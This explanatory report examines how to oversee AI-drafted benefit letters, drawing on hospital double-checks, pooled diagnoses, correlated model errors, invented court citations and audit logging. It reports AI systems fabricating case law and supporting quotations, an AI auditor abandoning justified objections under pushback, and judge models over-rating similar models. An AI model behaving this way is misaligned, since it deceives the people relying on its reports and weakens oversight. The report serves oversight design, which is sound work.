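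This may be partly because a hospital's second check is often not a separate judgment. Observers in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Compliance with mandatory double-checks was high, but *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Most were "primed", meaning the second nurse already knew the first one's answer. A summary of the study reports that these checks made little difference to the number or severity of errors.

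The same study found fewer and less serious errors when nurses double-checked doses without being required to. Checks might work when the people doing them think they are worthwhile. But the nurses chose which doses to check, so the difference could instead come from more careful nurses or quieter shifts.

Some second checks leave out the part that is wrong. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were already present when the nurses double-checked, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step together and did not recognise the error. In the others, the check evidently did not include that step. At the agency, this would be like a colleague confirming the name and amount on a letter without opening the lease.

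The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organization, replied to Koyama's review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*. ISMP concedes that good studies are lacking but still recommends independent double checks if hospitals use them judiciously. That seems a fair reading. The studies provide strong evidence against relying on a second signature, but little evidence about the value of a second judgment, because nurses so rarely make one.

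### Pooled diagnoses

Studies of pooled diagnosis come closer to testing independent judgments. Researchers take diagnoses that doctors made separately and combine them by a fixed rule. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) tested rules including a majority vote and a quorum, under which a patient comes back for more tests if enough radiologists recommend it. Each rule identified more of the patients with cancer than single radiologists did.

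Similar gains appear in general diagnosis. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) combined doctors' lists of possible diagnoses into one weighted list. Groups of two outperformed individual physicians, and accuracy rose with group size, up to nine. Groups of non-specialists also outperformed individual specialists in the specialists' own field. *Collective intelligence can help reduce medical misdiagnoses* describes a later test on 1,333 cases, in which accuracy rose from 46% for one diagnostician to 76% for ten.

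A gain from pooling only two doctors' diagnoses seems to conflict with Laux's point that two people are almost always too few to improve accuracy this way. Pooling probably helped here because the doctors gave ranked lists rather than yes-or-no votes. Two votes can only agree or cancel out, but combining two lists can put the right diagnosis first even when both doctors ranked it second.

Pooling judgments can also make decisions worse. *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2016) found that a group of doctors could outperform its best member only if the members were similarly accurate. When their accuracy differed too much, following the best doctor alone gave better results. The study used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*.

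An agency that pairs an expert with a novice should therefore not count their votes equally, but it can still send a letter for a further check when the novice objects.

These studies overstate the benefit of a second reviewer in one respect. A computer formed the groups by combining doctors' separate diagnoses, so no doctor read less carefully because a colleague was reading too, and none kept quiet out of respect for a senior. Zhao and colleagues list both among the problems that earlier research found in hospitals. Pooled diagnoses are therefore better evidence of what separate judgments can achieve than of how two people in the same office will perform.

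### AI models as second reviewers

A second AI model costs far less than a second official and does not tire. It might also make different mistakes from a person. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined 40,762 physician diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models. A physician and a model together did better than either alone. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

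The published figures allow a rough estimate of the error correlation. The best model failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% of cases, and individual physicians failed in 49%. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have failed in about 17% of cases. But physicians supplied the diagnosis in only 30% of the cases this model missed, so both failed in about 24%. *r* is therefore about 0.3 by the formula for unequal miss rates, and nearly the same for the weakest model. With that correlation, a model and an official at the agency who each caught 70% of errors would both miss 31 of the 200.

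That gain is useful, but it comes from teaching cases that an editorial board selected, and from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have long since replaced. The models' answers also matched each other more often than they matched physicians' answers, especially when both answers were wrong. The agency's drafts already come from an AI system, so the most important pairing is one model checking another.

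*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

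Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, tended to share more wrong answers. Choosing a model from a different company reduces the problem but does not remove it, because more accurate models shared more errors even across companies. Hidden relationships between models are also hard to spot. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

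These percentages measure how often two wrong answers match, whereas *r* measures how often two reviewers go wrong on the same items. If the second model only approves or rejects drafts, *r* determines how many errors get through. If it writes its own decision from the tenant's file and a program compares the two decisions, the match rate matters too, because the program flags wrong answers that differ. For example, if both models get the same 50 letters wrong and their answers match in 60% of them, 30 letters pass and the program flags the other 20.

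Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure closer to *r*. They start from error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. When the models have the same miss rate, this equals *r*. Their version also accounts for whether the wrong answers match and how much probability each model gave to each option. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate bands.

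Kim and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers accounted for the models' actual accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). This can happen because a judge that would make the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. For the agency, this means a reviewing model may underestimate the drafting model's error rate, particularly if the two are related.

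Both studies rely mainly on multiple-choice questions, and neither includes today's models. A benefit letter can be wrong in many more ways than an answer to a four-option question, so identical errors could be rarer. But if errors grow more alike as models improve, today's models would share more of them than the models studied. Goel and colleagues found only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend, but they could not establish what does. An agency has to measure the correlation for its own pair of models, and it can do so quickly with seeded errors because a model can process thousands of them in an afternoon.

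### Judging before seeing the other's answer

The easiest way to lower the correlation is for the agency's software to hide the first reviewer's decision and comments until the second reviewer has recorded his own decision. The software should also hide the first reviewer's identity, because a junior official may hesitate to contradict a senior one.

AI reviewers need the same protection. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a blog experiment, had one model audit another model's decisions in 150 borderline cases where the evidence did not fully support the decision. In 25 cases the audited model could not reply, and the auditor wrongly approved none of them. When the audited model could reply, the auditor dropped a justified objection in 12% of cases without new evidence. A reminder to stay independent reduced this to 4%.

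With only 25 cases in the comparison group, a true rate of 10% could have produced no false approvals, so the gap between the groups proves little. The order of events within the cases is more informative, since the auditor identified the problem and then dropped its objection after receiving an explanation. The blog suggests a rule that would also suit human reviewers: a reviewer may withdraw an objection only by citing evidence that answers it or by stating why the missing evidence was unnecessary. The author admits that this is strict and that people will argue about what counts as new evidence.

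Even with the verdict hidden, both officials still read the same fluent letter about a second payment in March, and it may mislead them both. To reduce this risk, the agency can vary what the reviewers see and do. One official might review the finished letter while the other gets only the tenant's file and works out the decision himself. The software then compares his result with the draft. This takes him longer, but he cannot simply accept the system's reading of the lease. It would not help if both officials worked from a record the AI system had altered.

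The agency could also divide the work, with one official concentrating on leases and the other on amounts. Together they will probably cover more, but they will find few of the same errors, so capture-recapture will overestimate how many remain. To get both good coverage and a usable estimate, the agency can divide the work this way for most letters and have both officials fully review a random sample.

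Reviewing every letter twice takes a lot of staff time. In the study of children's hospitals, a double-check took 6.4 minutes on average. If a second reading of a letter took as long, 10,000 letters a month would need about 1,070 hours. Zhao and colleagues advise hospitals to require double-checks only in higher-risk situations and to provide enough staff to do them. They found that nurses skip checks when interruptions are frequent, no colleague is free or the risk seems low. The agency might double-check every refusal and every repayment demand above a certain sum, and only a sample of the rest.

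### Deciding who settles disagreements

Two reviewers will often disagree, and the rule for settling disagreements affects the result as much as the reviewers' skill does. Suppose that each reviewer catches 70% of the errors and objects to 5% of the 9,800 correct letters, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule | Errors stopped, out of 200 | Correct letters held up, out of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
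| Either reviewer can stop a letter | 182 | 956 |
| Both must object | 98 | 25 |
| A third, equally skilled reviewer decides when they disagree | 157 | 71 |

Requiring both officials to object stops fewer errors than one official would alone. Letting a third colleague decide when they disagree prevents most of the false alarms, but he releases 25 wrong letters that one of the others had already identified. He would do better if he spent more time on each case and checked the tenant's documents instead of reading the draft a third time. He would have time to do this because only about 1,015 letters would reach him.

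Zöller and colleagues suggest a similar way to save reviewers' time in medicine. A second physician would see a case only if the first physician and a group of AI models disagreed, or if the first physician was unsure. At the agency, the official and a reviewing model would both judge every letter, and a colleague would handle the conflicts. But nobody would look again at errors that the official and the model both miss, because these never produce a disagreement. Adding staff to handle conflicts will not find them, so the agency also needs to send the colleague some letters on which the official and the model agreed.

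### The two-person rule in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article also names automation bias as a tendency they should remain aware of. It doesn't specify the number of reviewers for most systems.

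Article 14(5) is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face on camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover benefit letters. It also guards only against false matches, because it does not apply when the system overlooks someone.

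Under this rule, a false match leads to action only if both people wrongly confirm it, so the formula for joint misses applies. If each person wrongly confirmed 30% of false matches, then out of 200 false matches, both would confirm 18 if their errors were unrelated and 39 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. One reason to expect a correlation well above zero is that both reviewers see the same resemblance. The software searches a large database for the most similar face, so its false matches will tend to involve people who look alike.

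Much therefore depends on what "separately" means, and the article does not specify whether the second person may know the first one's answer. Recital 73, which accompanies the rule, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two, and suggests that automatically recording both verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Two log entries would satisfy that suggestion even if the second person had confirmed the match after seeing a colleague do so, much as most of the nurses' checks counted as double-checks. A stricter procedure would show the second person several similar faces without revealing which one the software had chosen.

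The EU and its member states can also exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the rule by law if they consider it disproportionate there. The rule might matter most in these fields, because a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

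## Checking outputs against records the AI did not write

Even if a fluent AI-written letter misleads two officials in the same way, it cannot change the payment register's entry for March. To check the letter against that entry, a clerk only has to find the right line and read it correctly. He doesn't need to know benefit law or judge how plausible the letter sounds.

Court citations allow the same kind of check. An American lawyer who relies on an earlier ruling gives its location in a published series of reports, so "995 F.2d 348" means volume 995 of the Federal Reporter, second series, page 348. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of a citation that pairs this location with a case called In re Grand Jury Subpoenas. Anyone who looks it up, even without legal knowledge, can see that the case there is Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co. instead.

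### What a record can settle

A record settles a claim if checking the claim against it leaves nothing important to interpret. Records can therefore settle whether something exists, how it is worded, what an amount was and when an event happened. They can only partly settle whether a source supports a statement, and they cannot settle whether a judgment is sound.

| Type of claim | In a court filing | In a benefit letter | Does a record settle it? |
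|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | This case exists | The agency made a second payment in March | Yes |
| Wording | The ruling contains this sentence | The lease contains this clause | Yes |
| Amount or date | The court ruled in 1993 | The payment was 640 euros | Yes |
| Support | The ruling backs this argument | The clause shows that the tenant has a lodger | Partly |
| Judgment | The court should follow the ruling here | Repayment would not cause hardship | No |

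Suppose a letter refuses benefit because the tenant has a lodger, and quotes a clause from her lease that lets her take one with the landlord's consent. The clerk can confirm that the lease exists and that the quotation is exact, but permission to take a lodger does not show that she has one. To notice this, he also has to compare what the clause means with the letter's claim.

Finding a case in a database shows that it exists, but failing to find it may only mean that the database is incomplete. Liu and colleagues' test set contained 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of American rulings, did not find. The AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors. GPT-5 flagged 25% and confirmed some of the others through further searches.

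The agency could easily run into this problem if the payments office records manual overrides, and therefore all duplicate payments, in a separate ledger. The program would then find only one payment in every case of double payment, and would hold back exactly the letters that were correct. Someone who knows how the office works has to point this out before the agency relies on the comparison.

The person checking also needs access to the record. Liu and colleagues report that commercial legal databases can charge up to 100 dollars per query, while Canada has a free national database, CanLII. One Canadian tribunal remarked that a simple CanLII search is enough to check whether a case exists. American courts can't assume that people who represent themselves can check so easily.

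### Invented citations in court filings

In Mata v. Avianca, lawyers opposing an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim used ChatGPT for their research. According to Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, they cited at least six rulings that did not exist. When the airline and the judge challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them $5,000 in June 2023, partly because they had stood by the fake rulings. The copies could not verify the citations because the same system had produced both.

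A Louisiana lawyer repeated the mistake in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). By his own account, after a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft, he asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr then found seven quotations that were missing from the original rulings or misrepresented them.

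Deleting an invented case does not fix an argument that relies on it. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, describes an Oregon case in which lawyers deleted fake citations but left the statements of law in place. The court ruled that this did not count as a correction. Similarly, an agency clerk who deletes the sentence about a second payment must also withdraw the demand for 640 euros based on it.

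*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had identified 2,334 cases involving such material by 23 November 2026. Many involve errors other than invented cases. LawDistrict analysed 3,609 documented errors and found that 53% were citations of cases that do not exist, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* (2026).

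### Who discovers them

Opposing lawyers often point out invented cases and judges sometimes find them, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. What share each group finds is unclear. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers' filings and found that 90% of the firms that had submitted the errors were solo practices or small. It did not count separately the errors that opponents and courts had found.

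Opponents have a good reason to check citations, because a fake one damages the other side. In LeTennier, a mortgage dispute described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the lender's lawyer discovered that six cases in the borrower's brief did not exist. The opponent doesn't have to be a lawyer. *The Cases That Don't Exist* (Cringely, 2026) describes a retired Air Force colonel who was suing over his health coverage without a lawyer. He thought the government's brief did not sound like the law it quoted, so he checked it and found fabricated quotations. His suspicion resembled the experienced official's doubt about the double payment, but he needed the sources to prove it.

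Opposing lawyers also miss errors. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal in which the judges noticed citations to at least three apparently fictitious cases while preparing for the hearing. Ten other citations misrepresented the law. One judge asked the opposing lawyer why he had not raised the errors.

Courts have begun to penalise lawyers who miss an opponent's fake citations. In at least two cases, judges refused to award such lawyers fees or grant them relief, according to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*.

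Other proposed rules would make the person who files a document responsible for checking it first. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a Texas proposal under which anyone who signs a filing would vouch that its citations, quotations and accounts of rulings are not fabricated. California's state bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. These rules would give lawyers a stronger reason to check, but a lawyer can sign such a statement without opening any of the cases, just as a nurse can sign for a second check that was not done independently.

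### Invented cases in judges' own orders

Sometimes nobody checks for AI errors before a court rules. In June 2025, a Georgia appeals panel vacated an order in which a judge had sided with a party that apparently relied on AI-generated citations. It seems to have been the first known ruling of its kind, according to *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025). Later that year, Senator Chuck Grassley publicly criticized two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings. Bloomberg Government counts these among the cases where AI hallucinations led judges themselves to make mistakes.

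In a California case, one side introduced invented cases, the other side's lawyer did not spot them, and the trial court cited them in its order. The appeals court nevertheless upheld that order, according to Reason's *AI in Court*. The opposing lawyer and the judge were in effect two more reviewers, but their legal training did not help, since an invented case can sound plausible to a lawyer. A clerk checking a list of the citations against a complete database would have had a better chance of catching them.

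A published order that mentions an invented case can also add that case to the records other lawyers search. Westlaw, a commercial database, therefore puts a notice near the top of rulings that mention such cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### Why the number of discovered cases is not a catch rate

Charlotin's database, like the agency's ordinary work, cannot be used to calculate a catch rate, because it contains only the errors that a court discussed, not the total. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) gives three reasons the database misses other errors. Many are never spotted, courts do not mention all of those that are, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely reach the databases where Charlotin and others could find them.

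The same count can therefore result from very different situations. The database gains 400 entries if it includes 40% of the 1,000 filings in a quarter that contain invented cases, or 10% of 4,000 such filings.

This makes the recent decline hard to interpret. According to Robert, Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem. He may be right, but the count would also fall if judges stopped remarking on an error that had become familiar, or if misrepresented cases, which a simple lookup does not reveal, replaced invented ones.

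Dividing the count by all court filings could greatly understate the error rate among AI-assisted ones. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* points out that most filings may have involved no AI.

A better method would be to draw a random sample of filings, check every citation in them, and count how many of the errors the opponent or the court had noticed. This would probably reveal errors that nobody had caught. When Liu and colleagues ran an AI system on excerpts from appellate briefs filed before 2022, it found more than ten citation errors that the human authors had made and overlooked.

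The agency should be equally careful when interpreting changes in its queue of mismatches. If the queue shrinks from 150 letters a month to 100, the drafts may have improved, or a programmer may have narrowed the comparison.

### How often the citations are wrong

Experiments avoid this difficulty because researchers can check every citation. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight versions of ChatGPT, released between late 2023 and late 2025. The requests resembled filings in which courts had found invented citations. The researchers then looked up more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener and Westlaw, and counted one as wrong if the case did not exist or its name did not match its address.

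About 25% of citations from the GPT-3.5 models were wrong. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of 2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Even a low rate matters in a document with many citations. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one wrong citation at a rate of 1.23%, and a 74% chance at 6.57%.

These figures don't measure whether the genuine cases supported the text. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, partly addresses that question. They put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search a legal database before they answer. The tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or cited a source that did not support it, so the figure includes errors other than unsupported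 citations. The tools have changed since then, but giving an AI system a real database to search evidently does not ensure that it represents the contents correctly.

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found that AI tools could misdescribe the cases they cited. A tool asked about a temporary insanity defence in Missouri, for example, might give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a case, but when the defender read the case, it did not match the tool's description.

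### Checking whether a source supports a statement

An AI model might be able to judge whether a source supports a statement when a lookup cannot settle it. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested this with about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. He replaced the cited case with an unrelated one in some citations, and in others changed only the page number, so that the cited page concerned the same dispute but no longer supported the statement. Fourteen model configurations received the passage and the text of the cited source, and had to decide whether the citation was right.

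| Change to the citation | Errors caught in court opinions | Errors caught in briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated case | 95% to 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Wrong page of the right case | 37% to 61% | 52% to 83% |

The models often accepted a page because it was on the right topic. In one example, a passage quoted a ruling on why courts must read statements in context, but the substituted page described competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation and claimed that the page explicitly contained supporting words that the model had made up. In about two thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined, the model invented a justification of this kind. A reviewer who read only the explanation would find it reassuring.

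Verma then told the models to check that quoted words appeared on the page and to reject a source that merely shared the topic. With these instructions, GPT-5 caught 68.8% of wrong pages in court opinions, up from 55.5%, but it also flagged 16.9% of correct citations, up from 11.6%. If these rates held for the agency's letters, with one citation in each, GPT-5 would catch 138 of the 200 errors instead of 111, but the agency would have to investigate about 520 more correct letters.

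Part of this work does not need a language model. Most of the wrong-page examples contained quotations, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted text was nowhere on the page. An ordinary text search would have shown that. The agency could use a text search to compare every quoted clause with the lease and send only the exact quotations to a person, who would decide whether they support the letter. The search would have to allow for scanning errors, which can make a genuine quotation look false.

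Liu and colleagues' results also show the effect of missing information. They gave GPT-5 search tools and asked it to find errors planted in excerpts from briefs. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. A page number is easy to check against a good record, but about a fifth of the opinions that the AI systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

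GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only about 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error, although half the excerpts in the test set had one. The share of false flags would be even larger in ordinary briefs, where errors are presumably rarer.

People do not always agree on whether a source supports a claim either. Verma had three legal analysts judge whether citations were right. Ten citations from court opinions and ten from briefs went to all three analysts, who were unanimous on nine from the opinions and eight from the briefs. The sample is tiny, but it fits the idea that a record only partly settles such questions, because trained readers can disagree about what the same page supports.

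### How auditors rank evidence

Outside records also differ in how far the agency can trust them. Financial auditors face the same problem with a company's accounts, and their standards offer some general rules. Both the international standard, ISA 500, and the American one, AS 1105 from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), treat evidence from an independent source as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company. Internal evidence is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly ranks above evidence obtained through someone else, and originals rank above copies. ISA 500 also ranks documents above oral statements.

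The copies in Mata v. Avianca would have fared poorly under these rules because they came from the lawyers under suspicion, who had obtained them from ChatGPT, and no originals existed.

For the letter demanding 640 euros, an auditor might rank the evidence about March as follows, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | Where it comes from | How the auditor gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The letter's claim of two payments | The AI system under review | She reads the draft |
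| A colleague's statement that there was one payment | The payments office | He tells her on the phone |
| A printout of the register | The payments office | A caseworker attaches it to the file |
| The register entry | The payments office | She opens the register herself |
| A list of the agency's transfers in March | The agency's bank | The bank sends it to her directly |

The standards do not prescribe this exact order. A well-informed colleague on the phone may be more useful than an old printout. The AI system's own note that it had checked the register would belong near the top of the table, among the weakest evidence, because it comes from the system under review.

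The register is independent of the AI system but not of the agency. If the payments office recorded a transfer wrongly, or an employee hid one, the program would check the letter against a false record and might approve it. The bank's list could reveal the problem. Asking the bank about every letter would be impractical, so the agency might check all 10,000 letters against the register and use bank records only for a sample and for disputed repayments.

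Auditors also have to consider whether evidence is relevant to the claim. The bank can reliably confirm that only one payment left the agency's account in March, but not whether the tenant was entitled to it. If the letter refused benefit because of a lodger, the auditor would learn more from an official who had read the lease and spoken to the tenant than from any bank statement.

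## Deciding what to log

The payment register and the bank's list can show that the demand for 640 euros is wrong, but not what caused the error. The drafting system may have received the correct entry and misread it. Its query to the register may have returned the same payment twice. Or a caseworker may have typed a mistaken note about a double payment into the tenant's file months earlier. Each cause produces the same letter but needs a different fix. A reviewer needs a log of how the system drafted the letter to tell these causes apart when the tenant appeals a year later.

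### The log of one letter

| What to log | In the 640-euro case | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The tenant's file as the system received it, with caseworkers' notes | Was the error already in the file? |
| Model version | The exact version that ran that day | Which other letters might have the same fault? |
| Instructions | The agency's standing prompt and letter template | Did the agency's own wording cause the error? |
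| Sources retrieved | The benefit rules and lease pages that the system consulted | Did it have the right documents, in their current form? |
| Tool calls and results | The query to the payment register and the reply | What did the system look up, and what came back? |
| First draft | The letter before anyone edited it | Did the error come from the system or the official? |
| The official's judgment before seeing the draft | "One payment, nothing to repay" | What would she have decided alone? |
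| Her judgment after seeing it | "Repayment due" | Did the draft change her mind? |
| Final text | The letter that the tenant received | What did the agency tell her? |
| Authorisation | Who released the letter, when, and under what authority | Who was responsible for sending it? |

The log has to preserve the file as it was when the model read it. If the log only links to the file, and a caseworker deletes a mistaken note in June, a reviewer the following spring will find nothing wrong with the file and blame the model for an error the note caused.

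The official's first judgment takes the most work to record, because she has to work out the case herself before she opens the draft, so the agency could ask for it only in a random sample of cases. Without it, her approval could mean either that she reached the same result independently or that she accepted the draft unread. The agency can also keep the reasoning text that some models write before they answer, although it is not always a reliable account of how they reached the answer.

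### Keeping or discarding the first draft

Draft One, made by the American police supplier Axon, uses a version of ChatGPT to write police reports from body-camera audio. The officer edits the draft, signs an acknowledgement and copies the text into the official report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, investigated the product in July 2025 and found that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. The audit log recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the draft contained. If a report described a suspect making a threatening gesture, nobody could check whether the officer had seen it or the software had inferred it from the audio.

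Some police departments could not list the reports that the software had helped to write. The department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it had no way to search for them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for a disclosure sentence that each contained. An auditor could therefore draw a sample of these reports in Palm Beach County but not in Lafayette.

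An Axon product manager said the company did not store drafts "by design", because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon added that the product mirrors the established police practice of saving only the final, approved report. That argument has some force, since nobody expects an officer to keep every sentence she deletes. EFF replies that these drafts, unlike an officer's own, have two authors. An officer can explain in court why she changed her own wording, but she may not remember which sentences the software supplied.

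California has since required police agencies to keep the first draft, meaning the initial narrative that AI alone produced, for as long as they keep the official report. The governor approved the law, SB 524, in October 2025, according to GovBuddy's *SB 524*. Section 13663 of the California Penal Code sets this rule and also requires agencies to maintain an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any footage used. Each report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign it to verify that she reviewed it and that the facts are correct. While the bill was pending, EFF argued that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply.

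An earlier version of the bill (California Legislature, 2025) would have required police to keep all drafts, but the law as enacted appears to require only the first. Suppose an officer discards a first draft that mentions no threatening gesture and generates a second that does. Anyone who compared the first draft with the signed report would conclude that the officer had added the gesture herself.

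The housing agency would need to keep the system's first drafts to know how often the system is wrong. An auditor with only the final letters would see just the 60 errors that the official missed, and would put the error rate at 0.6% instead of 2%. A manager who relied on that figure might stop having an official check the drafts, which would more than triple the number of wrong letters.

### Five properties of an auditable system

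The drafting system may also act as an agent, an AI system that carries out a series of actions with tools such as database queries. Auditability then means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify the agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards. Several organisations usually share responsibility for this. The developer builds the logging, the organisation that uses the agent adapts it to its own rules, and whoever coordinates several agents has to keep their logs consistent.

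Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, divide auditability into five properties, each of which answers a question that an auditor would ask:

- Action recoverability: what did the system do? A log may record a query to the payment register but omit the search terms and the reply. The auditor then knows that the system looked, but not what it found.
- Lifecycle coverage: in what circumstances did it act? An automatic check might block a draft several times before a reworded version passes. If the log contains only the last attempt, the letter looks routine.
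- Policy checkability: can the auditor decide from the log whether the system followed the rules?
- Responsibility attribution: which people and programs were responsible, from the person who set the task to the tool that carried it out?
- Evidence integrity: could anyone have changed the log since? The answer depends on how the agency stores it.

They argue that an auditor needs all five, because any one can fail while the other four are met. They also propose ways to measure the five. For action recoverability, one measure is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and another is the share of necessary details the log preserves for each action. A log that records every query but omits every reply would score 100% on the first measure and poorly on the second.

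An auditor who checks a log *L* against a policy rule π may find that the system complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log does not contain enough information to decide. Nian and colleagues write the third result as π(*L*) = ⊥. They show that it occurs whenever a detail the rule requires is missing from every entry that could help decide whether the system complied.

Suppose the agency requires an official to approve any demand above 500 euros before it goes out. To check compliance, an auditor needs the amount of each demand, the time it was approved and the time it was posted. If the software records that an official approved each demand but not when, the auditor can't confirm that any demand above 500 euros followed the rule, however much else the software logs. The agency should therefore write down its rules first, then use them to decide which details to log.

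*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. The paper reviews 89 sources and concludes that few documented systems achieve all three reliably. To show who is responsible when the drafting system opens a tax file, the agency's log would need to name the case, the official who assigned it and the permission used, as well as the system. Otherwise an official could use the system to obtain a file she has no right to open, without anyone noticing.

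Logging in this much detail need not slow a system down much. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, their group's program, which intercepts each tool call, checks it against rules and records it. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. If each of the agency's letters took ten tool calls, it would make 100,000 calls a month, and the median delay would add up to about 14 minutes. Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, a rate that would produce about 1,200 false alarms among the agency's monthly calls. A program that only recorded calls would not raise these false alarms.

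By their assessment, Aegis directly supports four of the five properties. It only partly supports the fifth, responsibility attribution, because it records which program made a call but not the full chain of people and agents behind it. They also acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools and that they have not fully audited a working system. The delay figures therefore support the claim that logging is fast, but not the claim that an auditor with such a log would reach the right verdict.

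Recovering the information later is much harder. The same group developed a method that hides statistical signals in text as several agents write it, so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which part. In the main tests, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers in a tougher test, it attributed only 21% to 24% correctly, and other methods attributed 0% to 4%.

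### Logging changes to the system

To explain why a whole month's letters got worse, the agency needs a record of what changed in the system and who allowed it, in addition to the log of each letter. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single chronological record covering the choice of a model, testing, launch, and later changes and incidents.

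The design has three layers. In the first, small additions to existing software capture technical events, such as a new model version or a changed prompt. People add their decisions to the same record, including approvals, temporary waivers of a safeguard, and formal statements, such as confirmation that a test is complete. For each decision, they record who is responsible, the reason, what it applies to, any conditions and the supporting documents. The second layer stores these entries in order. The third lets an auditor search them and rebuild the history of one model or one installation, because every entry uses the same identifiers.

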